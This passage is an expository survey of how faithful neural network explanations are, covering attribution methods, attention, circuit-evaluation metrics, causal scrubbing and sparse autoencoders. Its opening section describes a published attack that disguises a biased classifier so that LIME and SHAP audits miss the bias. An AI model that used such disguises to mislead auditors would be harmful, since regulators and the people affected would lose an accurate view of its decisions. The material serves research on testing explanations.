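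A developer can exploit the altered copies to hide a classifier's bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and expects a regulator to inspect it with one of these tools. The researchers built a disguised classifier with a detector that separates real records from altered copies. If a record looks real, the classifier applies a biased rule that decides purely by race or gender. Otherwise, it applies a harmless rule that uses an unrelated input.

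The copies are easy to detect because they are unrealistic. LIME adds random noise to every value in a record, while SHAP replaces some values with typical ones from other records. Slack and colleagues tried the disguise on data about criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), crime in US communities, and German loan applicants. On unseen records, they counted how often the disguise moved the top attribution from race or gender to the harmless input.

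| Data | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Agreement with the biased rule, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME assigned race a coefficient of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 afterwards, while the harmless input's coefficient rose from 0 to 0.42. The version built to deceive LIME followed the biased rule on every real record. The version built to deceive SHAP sometimes misclassified real records as altered ones, so the disguise also removed some of the bias.

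The attack was less effective against SHAP when the harmless rule used two inputs together, succeeding for 67% of the COMPAS records and 71% of the community records. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the summation property, which tends to spread credit over several inputs when no single one explains the output. An exact sum therefore gives only limited protection here.

The attack requires a dishonest developer and a good detector, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. But the attack works only because LIME and SHAP rely on the classifier's behaviour on inputs that never arise in practice. Training puts few constraints on this behaviour in an honestly developed network too, so an attribution could mislead in the same way without anyone intending it.

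### Small changes and rival methods

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs in ways a person could not see. The predicted class stayed the same, but the saliency maps shifted to parts of the image that people would not consider important. The attack worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), photographs often lie close to the boundary between two classes. An ordinary adversarial attack pushes a photograph across that boundary, but this one pushes it along the boundary.

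If we let the small network's inputs take values between 0 and 1, it shows how a gradient can change so abruptly. At (0.5, 0.49) the output is −0.5, and the correct gradients are −1 for x1 and 0 for x2. At (0.5, 0.51) the output is almost the same, −0.48, but "both present" has become active, so the correct gradients are now 1 for x1 and 2 for x2.

Ghorbani and colleagues also note that the different maps they found do not prove that the method is broken, because a map drawn after the change measures sensitivity at the new input. If two nearly identical images activate different units, an accurate local explanation should reflect this. But a person who sees one map highlighting a bird's head may wrongly expect the network to rely on the head in every similar photograph.

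Different methods can also give conflicting attributions for the same input. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Some conflict is unavoidable because an output can be divided exactly in several ways, as in the small network, and a practitioner who wants to know which inputs were important has little basis for choosing among the methods.

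*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks that makes two attribution methods agree more closely. The developer decides how much weight to give this goal. Closer agreement makes the choice of method less important, but agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because both methods can be wrong in the same way.

### Attention weights as reasons

In models with attention, people often skip these methods and read the attention weights directly. An attention head gives each position it draws on a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average vectors from those positions. The set of weights looks like a ready-made attribution, with one positive number per word.

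An attention weight shows how much of a position's vector the head takes, but not how much that vector affects the output. The vector may be small, or later layers may not use it. It may carry information from neighbouring words as well as the word at its own position. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed corrections, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors.

Jain and Wallace began the main dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, with an attention layer added. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they found that attention weights did not necessarily correlate strongly with importance scores from gradients. They also searched for and found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.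 They argued that if the network could give the same answer with its attention elsewhere, the original weights did not explain the answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search set each weight freely, whereas in the real network trained parameters compute the weights and have to work for every text. With this constraint, the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second possible explanation does not refute the first. The comparison with gradients is inconclusive too, since a low correlation counts against attention only if gradients are the better guide.

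Serrano and Smith used a more direct test in 2019, removing words in order of importance and recording how soon the network's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient identified the important words better than the weight alone. This supports the view that the weights show where information comes from but not how the rest of the network uses it. But the test removes words without retraining the network, so the earlier worry about unfamiliar inputs applies.

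Researchers still use attention as an explanation, though some now make more modest claims for it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The paper presents attention over the sentences of the case as a partial explanation, and checks whether predictions change without the most heavily weighted sentences.

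*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where the pressure to produce the word was high, the failures showed no less attention to "Do not" and no more to the forbidden word, on average. "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 in both groups, and the forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These figures average over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads. But a person who looked only at the averages could not tell whether the model was about to follow the instruction.

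### The same function by different routes

A better method might avoid any of these failures, but another objection applies to some methods even when they work as intended. Integrated gradients satisfies a condition called implementation invariance, which requires a method to give each input the same attribution in any two networks that compute the same function. A method that satisfies this condition cannot show what the two networks do differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* explains that integrated gradients satisfies it because the method uses gradients, which depend only on the function. SHAP also satisfies it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, but relevance propagation does not, as the four cancelling units showed.

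Consider two networks that each take two test marks and return the higher one:

Network A: ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network B: ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Network A starts with the first mark and adds any amount by which the second exceeds it. Network B starts with the second mark and adds any amount by which the first exceeds it. For marks of zero or more, their outputs are always equal. Suppose the marks are 3 and 1 and the attribution baseline is (0, 0).

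| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the starting mark | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution of the excess | 0 | 2 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients for x1 and x2 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Shapley values for x1 and x2 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| Output without the excess unit | 3 | 1 |

The integrated gradients suggest that the network used the first mark and ignored the second. This describes network A reasonably well. In network B, however, the second mark adds 1 through one unit and subtracts 1 through the other, so its attribution is zero even though it affects both units. Setting the excess unit to zero reveals this difference between the networks, but changing the marks cannot, as long as they stay at zero or above.

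A method can satisfy both this condition and the randomisation test. Randomising a network's weights normally changes the function it computes, so a method's attributions can change under randomisation and still be the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

Giving up implementation invariance does not by itself explain how a network computes its output. Under the z⁺ rule described earlier, relevance propagation gives 3 and 0 for network A but 2 and 1 for network B. A reader could tell from these scores that the networks differ, but not that one of them subtracts the second mark from the first. The basic rule gives 3 and 0 for both networks, so a method without implementation invariance may still fail to distinguish them.

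For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a network computes its outputs. If two networks compute the same insurance premium for every customer, a customer who asks how much age added to the bill should get the same answer for both. A regulator who asks whether a decision depends on race is also asking about the function from inputs to outputs, as long as the answer comes from realistic cases. Attributions can answer such questions well, within the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for local questions.

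How a network computes its output matters to anyone who plans to modify it or needs to predict its behavior on untested inputs. The two networks agree on all marks of zero or more. But if a new marking scheme allows penalties and a student receives −1 and −2, network A returns 0 and network B returns 1, both of which are higher than either mark.

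## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

In most tests of faithfulness, a researcher changes the input or something inside the network, then compares the result with what the explanation implies. For example, setting the excess unit to zero could distinguish network A from network B, but trying different marks of zero or more could not. The tests differ in how many changes they cover, and explanations that pass a lenient test often fail a stricter one.

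### Matching people's reasons and matching the model's

The easiest test asks whether an explanation picks out the evidence that a person would pick. It measures plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and it can give a different verdict from tests on the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They scored attribution methods by agreement with these passages and also by two deletion tests. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted answer on text x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights:

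comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a film review, 0.60 without the highlighted words, and 0.90 from those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the highlighted words nearly reproduce the prediction. For methods that rank every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These are their results for film reviews:

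| Ranking of words | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with human judgments, but LIME did best on both deletion tests. On a dataset of factual claims, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.037, hardly more than deleting random words did (0.034). Deleting the words LIME scored highest lowered it by 0.212.

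Deletion also produces text unlike the training data, and the scores are sometimes odd. On a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, so the model was more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the whole text. The other words may have counted against the answer, or the model may respond unpredictably to fragments, and the score does not show which.

DeYoung and colleagues exempt one design from the deletion tests, in which one network selects a passage and a second network receives only that passage. They consider the passage faithful by construction. The second network cannot have used words it never received, but the passage does not explain why the first network chose it or how the second turned it into an answer.

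### An OR gate with both inputs on

Necessity and sufficiency can come apart even in a network that we understand completely:

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

For inputs of 0 or 1, this is an OR gate, with an output of 1 if at least one input is 1. At (1, 1), the deletion tests give these results:

| Highlighted inputs | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output from them alone | Sufficiency |
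|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and either one alone produces the full output, removing only x1 changes nothing. A test of necessity therefore rates x1 as irrelevant, while a test of sufficiency rates it as a perfect explanation. Both results are correct because the tests measure different properties of x1.

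Only the pair passes both tests, but listing the pair does not show how the inputs combine. The pair also passes both tests at (1, 1) in an AND gate, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where the output needs both inputs. Shapley values measured from (0, 0) do not distinguish the two gates either, because they are a half for each input in both. A reader therefore cannot use the list or the Shapley values to predict what happens when x1 is removed.

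Components inside a language model can combine like the inputs to AND and OR gates. Most methods for finding circuits start with the intact model and remove connections one at a time, keeping those whose removal changes the output. As *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* explains, this finds every connection into an AND gate but can discard all but one of the connections into an OR gate. One can also start with the model's activations on an altered prompt and restore the original ones. This finds every connection into an OR gate but misses some into an AND gate, because restoring one connection alone has no effect there.

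The paper combines the two procedures. A connection that matters only under removal belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both has an additive effect. The researchers checked this classification on GPT-2 small and found that removing one connection into a supposed OR gate had little effect, whereas removing one into a supposed AND gate did about as much damage as removing two.

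### Running a circuit alone

In 2022, a study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues set the pattern for testing circuits. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, which find the names in a sentence, discard the repeated one and output the other. To test it, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with an average and let the 26 run. They then measured how far the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's, averaged over many sentences. This lead was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

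A smaller circuit did better on this measure. It lacked the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name, but it came within 0.1 of the full model. Anyone who judged by this score alone would prefer the circuit that leaves out more of the mechanism. Their completeness test, which removes the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model, guards against this by requiring a small difference for every K:

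| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

Suppose that each of the two parallel circuits in their example can produce the full output of 1. If C contains only one of them and K is all of C, the difference is |0 − 1| = 1, which shows that C is missing the other circuit.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences for their circuit and much larger ones for the smaller circuit. But a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the original lead, and similarly large ones for the smaller circuit. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what these sets had in common.

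Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John instead. Nobody had used these sentences to find the circuit, so the prediction is independent evidence for it, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such examples without the circuit.

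The same two ideas work for a single prediction. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and extracted circuits for individual prompts. They scored each circuit by two ratios:

faithfulness = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

completeness = P(model without the circuit) / P(full model)

P is the probability of the predicted word, and a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.2 on completeness. The 11 neurons alone gave "eat" a probability of about 0.93, and the model without them still gave it about 0.20. The second probability is high for one word out of a whole vocabulary, which suggests that the circuit omits something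 useful. Both tests ablate only neurons, so attention heads keep running and their contribution isn't measured. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons that reached a faithfulness of 0.95.

### What takes the place of a removed component

A circuit's score depends on what the researcher substitutes for the parts outside it. Suppose a head adds 5 + s to the output on every sentence about two people, where s is +1 or −1 depending on which name came first. On a sentence with s = +1, the head adds 6.

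| Replacement | Value substituted | Apparent contribution of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Average over similar sentences | 5 | 1 |
| Activation from a sentence with s = −1 | 4 | 2 |

Replacing the head's output with zero removes everything the head supplies, including the constant 5, which later layers might use as a sign that the next word should be a name. Using the average or the swapped-in activation keeps the constant and removes only the information that varies between sentences. Choosing a replacement for a component's output is therefore the same problem as choosing a baseline for the inputs.

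Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried such variations on the GPT-2 small circuit. Replacing activations with ones from other sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Cutting individual connections gave much higher scores than replacing the outputs of whole heads, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers might have arrived at a different circuit if they had seen different scores.

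The problem persists when the true algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection if the test sets it to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if the test swaps in activations from another input, which leaves the information intact. An earlier study had used the zero-based circuit as the right answer and concluded that three automatic search methods were imperfect. All three methods relied on swapped-in activations, and they recovered the corresponding circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared them with it.

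They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a circuit until someone specifies the ablation. Researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and with averages if they take that decision for granted and ask only which name the model chooses.

For anyone explaining a single prediction, the spread between prompts is more worrying than the choice of average. With the method held fixed, scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The score is the circuit's lead for one name divided by the model's, so it becomes very large when the model barely prefers that name. If the model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, for example, the score is 10,100%. Even the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so on many sentences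 a circuit with a good average did not match the model.

### Interventions that activate a dormant pathway

The interventions described so far replace whole heads, neurons or connections. Researchers often want to test something smaller, such as one direction in a layer's activations that represents one concept. They swap the activation along that direction between two prompts and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the answer can change as expected even when the model doesn't use that direction.

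Their example is a network with one input and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

Only h3 carries the signal. The unit h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and h2 is connected but always zero. Now take the input x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), and swap in the activation from x = 3 along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. The two inputs differ along this direction because of h1, but the swap spreads the difference over both units:

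h = (2, 1, 1), output = 2·1 + 1·1 = 3

The swap switches on h2, which is inactive on every real input. The output is exactly what the input 3 would have produced, so the direction wrongly appears to carry the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal about which name came first using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the model's answer as intended. Swapping along the direction found in one MLP layer removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead, but swapping that layer's entire output slightly increased the lead. When they kept only the part of the direction that later layers can receive, the effect fell to 13.5%. The disconnected part, which later layers can't receive, had no effect by itself. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the disconnected part only reduced the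 effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, so this direction probably does carry the signal.

Such illusions are probably common, because their conditions are easy to meet. The MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 activations but writes to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation. But in the three-unit network, what counts as dormant depends on the choice of coordinates, and a suitable rotation turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

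A successful intervention therefore shows that the model *can* respond to a change along a direction, but not that it normally does. For this reason, the validity requirement of Madsen and colleagues rules out interventions that put the network into states outside its training.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation implies that many things don't matter, and causal scrubbing tests all of these implications at once. The method, which Chan and colleagues (2022) developed at Redwood Research, requires the explanation to specify what information each component uses. It then replaces each component's activation with one from a randomly chosen input that agrees on that information. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

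The small network from earlier, 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1), outputs 1 at (1, 1). If an explanation claims that the unit "both present" responds only to x2, then replacing the unit's activation with its activation on (0, 1), where x2 is also 1, should leave the output unchanged. But that activation is 0, so the output becomes −1. If the replacement is drawn from (0, 1) and (1, 1) with equal probability, the output averages 0 instead of 1. If the explanation instead claims that the unit responds to the presence of both inputs, the replacement can only come from (1, 1) itself, and the output stays at 1.

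An explanation that says every detail of the input matters leaves nothing to replace, so it passes scrubbing automatically. Scrubbing therefore penalises explanations that wrongly treat details as irrelevant, but researchers have to judge separately whether an explanation is simple enough to be useful.

The full procedure treats every path from input to output separately. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That gives 26 routes per layer and about 10^17 paths over 12 layers, before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments because the number of paths often makes it impractical.

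### Random circuits and known answers

A score of 87% is hard to interpret unless we know how random circuits of the same size score. We can draw many such circuits and rank the proposed one among them. A circuit no better than random would have a 1% chance of beating 99 random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. The paper applies these tests to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand met the criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

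Another advantage of circuits built in by hand is that the right answer is known. Compiled transformers share this advantage but do not process natural language. As a compromise, Korznikov and colleagues built a model that learned from ordinary sentences but allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Its neurons can therefore serve as a reference for methods meant to recover a network's units. For one layer, Korznikov and colleagues compared what the neurons write to the residual stream with what two methods recovered, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Even with the right number of units and the right number active, a transcoder averaged 0.709 and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, averaged 0.465.

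*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on four tasks and five language models. One track tests how well methods locate a variable that the task requires inside the model. Each method supplies a location and a way of reading the variable there, and is scored on whether intervening on the variable changes the model's behaviour as expected. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Work by Makelov and colleagues gives some reason for caution about DAS's lead, because an intervention test can reward a direction that the model does not normally use.

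The other track compares methods for finding circuits. It scores each method's circuits at many sizes, because a single size could favour one method by chance. Let F(s) be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction s of the connections, with 1 for a perfect match. The benchmark computes two areas, which are nearly averages because the sizes run from 0.001 to 1:

CPR = area under F(s)

CMD = area under |1 − F(s)|

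If F is 0.8 over half of the range and 1.2 over the other half, CPR is about 1, which looks perfect, but CMD is about 0.2. The two differ because CMD counts an overshoot as a departure from the model, while CPR counts it as better performance. Both areas give most of the weight to large circuits. Circuits with fewer than 2% of the connections, the only ones a person might read, contribute less than 2% of the score.

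Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits either estimate each connection's effect or train a mask to switch connections off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later gains from combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects are unstable.

### Circuits that miss the model's errors

Nearly all these scores measure how well a circuit performs the task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits also make the same mistakes as the full model. They split prompts by whether the model answered correctly and counted, within each group, how often the circuit chose the same answer as the model. On prompts the model got wrong, the circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

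On the two-names task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name for 884 of 100,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one by one if the output barely changes, EAP-IG ranks them by a gradient-based estimate of their effects, and Edge Pruning trains a gate for each. With averages in place of the removed parts, the results were:

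| Circuit | Share of the model's average lead recovered | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the correct name. These circuits behave rather like an idealised version of the model. Overall agreement conceals this failure, because a rule that always gave the correct name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of all prompts and reproduce none of its errors. The automatic methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution, not the right answer, so their goal doesn't explain the bias towards correct answers.

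With activations swapped in from other prompts, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on the model's correct answers fell to about 91%. The gap between the two can therefore narrow because a circuit has become worse overall. On a second task, predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, swapping shrank the manual circuit's gap from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because its agreement on correct answers dropped from 77% to 47%. The EAP-IG circuit was an exception on this task. With averages, it reproduced more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

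Zhang and colleagues considered several reasons why circuits fail to reproduce a model's errors, including that errors are rare in the examples used to find a circuit. But on science questions from the MIB benchmark, the model Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of those examples wrong, and a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. Giving errors half the weight during the search raised ACDC's agreement with the model on the two-names errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

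Another possible reason is that a model's errors tend to be choices made by a narrow margin, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin. For Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, the narrow margins accounted for the whole gap. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 54.9% of the errors and only 46.7% of the correct answers with equally narrow margins. On the two-names task, the margins explained little of the gap, since the manual circuit still agreed with 94.9% of narrow-margin correct answers and 14.8% of narrow-margin errors.

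That left the possibility that the circuit omits the components responsible for the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back to the manual circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the logits towards the wrong name, with a similar loss of correct answers, reproduced 20%.

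One of the restored influences came from an irrelevant word. GPT-2 small wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The heads added in the larger circuit carry information about the object, here the bone, and this information changes how existing heads suppress the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the information these heads would have carried if the object had been a snack, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. They could not determine what about the object matters. In a smaller number of cases, the error depended on how five first-layer heads processed the correct name.

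The published description of the circuit, which discards the repeated name and outputs the other, does not account for the effect of the bone. It describes well how GPT-2 small usually succeeds, but it cannot explain this answer, because the circuit run alone would have output "Sara". People are especially likely to want an explanation when a model has made a mistake, so this is a serious weakness in any explanation of a single prediction that relies on a circuit identified from average behavior over many prompts. At a minimum, the circuit should produce the model's actual answer on the prompt being explained.

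The repair enlarged the circuit from 26 head positions to 89 and made it much harder to read. Zhang and colleagues studied only one circuit in this detail, and they regard reproducing the model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A circuit could still reach the same wrong answer through a different computation.

### Proof

Each of these tests tries only some of the possible interventions, whereas a proof covers every case in a stated range. For inputs, the usual question is which ones guarantee the prediction, meaning that if they keep their current values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take. In the OR gate at (1, 1), either input alone guarantees an output of 1. In the small network at (1, 1), only the two inputs together guarantee a positive output, because the output is 0 at (0, 1) and −1 at (1, 0).

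The sufficiency test of DeYoung and colleagues tries one replacement for the words that are not highlighted, whereas a guarantee covers every possible replacement. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would have 2^784 versions if each pixel were black or white, too many for a computer to check one by one. Verification programs check whole ranges of inputs at once. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed such guarantees in 2019 for networks with at most a few dozen hidden neurons. In *VeriX* (2023), Wu, Wu and Barrett extended the approach to small classifiers of digits and traffic signs, but only guaranteed the prediction against limited changes to each pixel outside the explanation.

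Such a guarantee is strict, but it depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. Like integrated gradients, it therefore cannot distinguish network A from network B for marks of zero or more.

An explanation can be tested by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for small transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, that takes about 17 million runs and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof has to rely on a claim about the mechanism, for example that attention goes mainly to the largest number, and must bound the error wherever the claim is only approximately true. If the claim is badly wrong, the proven accuracy will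 be far below the real one. The length of the proof and the tightness of the bound together therefore measure how much of the mechanism the explanation captures.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no pattern accumulated, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Running the network once on a fixed input already proves its output, so a proof about a single prediction is informative only if it also covers other inputs or altered components. The transformers in this study had one layer, compared with 12 in GPT-2 small.

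## Which parts of a network can serve as the units of explanation

Wang and colleagues built their circuit from attention heads, and other researchers have used neurons or connections, because these parts are already defined by the network's design. But the concepts a network learns may not correspond to these parts. Researchers have therefore proposed other units, which can be compared by whether the network itself computes with them and whether each has a single meaning that a short label can convey.

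| Unit | Does the network compute with it? | Does it have one meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Yes | Sometimes, but many neurons respond to unrelated things |
| Attention head | Yes | Sometimes, but one job can span several heads |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Not directly, because a second network defines it | Often, but training can split or distort meanings |
| Transcoder feature | No, it belongs to an imitation of the MLP | Often, with similar faults |
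| Weight component (a simple slice of a weight matrix) | Largely, since the components nearly add up to the weights | Often, in the one small language model that researchers have fully decomposed |

### Superposition

A layer would be easy to explain if each of its neurons stood for one concept. But according to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a direction in the layer's activations, and the directions can overlap because only a few concepts are present in any one text.

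Take a layer with two activations and three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

law = (−0.5, 0.87)

chemistry = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later ReLU unit can detect a concept by using the concept's direction as its weights. For a text about law, the layer holds (−0.5, 0.87). The law unit's weighted sum is then 1, while the French and chemistry units each get −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Two numbers can therefore represent three concepts without error, as long as only one concept is present at a time. For a text about French law, the layer holds the sum of the French and law directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the French and law units each get 0.5 instead of 1.

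The first activation is positive for French and negative for both law and chemistry. The second is positive for law and negative for chemistry. An explanation that listed the two activations would be accurate, but nobody could give either one a sensible label, because neither has a single meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concept directions from the activations alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard recipe. An encoder turns the activations x into feature activations z, most of which are zero, and a decoder adds up one direction d_j for each active feature:

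z = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j + c

Training adjusts the encoder weights W, the directions d_j and the constants b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Dictionaries are usually large. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained 73,728 features on Gemma-2 2B's residual stream of 2,304 numbers.

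The penalty on activity can lead the autoencoder to learn features that the network does not use. The features "French" and "law" can reproduce the activations for French law, (0.5, 0.87), if each has an activity of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature that points in the direction of French law can reproduce them alone. Its activity would also be 1, the length of (0.5, 0.87), so the penalty would be only λ. If French law comes up often in the training texts, the autoencoder can lower its loss by adding this feature, even if no later unit uses French law as a separate concept.

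Larger dictionaries have more room for such entries. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, trained on a small language model, and found that nearly all the extra features were used. The number of units in an explanation therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the analyst chose.

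In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the feature "Paris" also contains the direction for "capital city". The "capital city" feature can then stay inactive on texts about Paris, which lowers the sparsity penalty. A person who trusts that feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing Paris as a capital.

### The case against dictionary features

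Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if their random starting values differ (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, cited in Korznikov et al.). The network is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the autoencoders.

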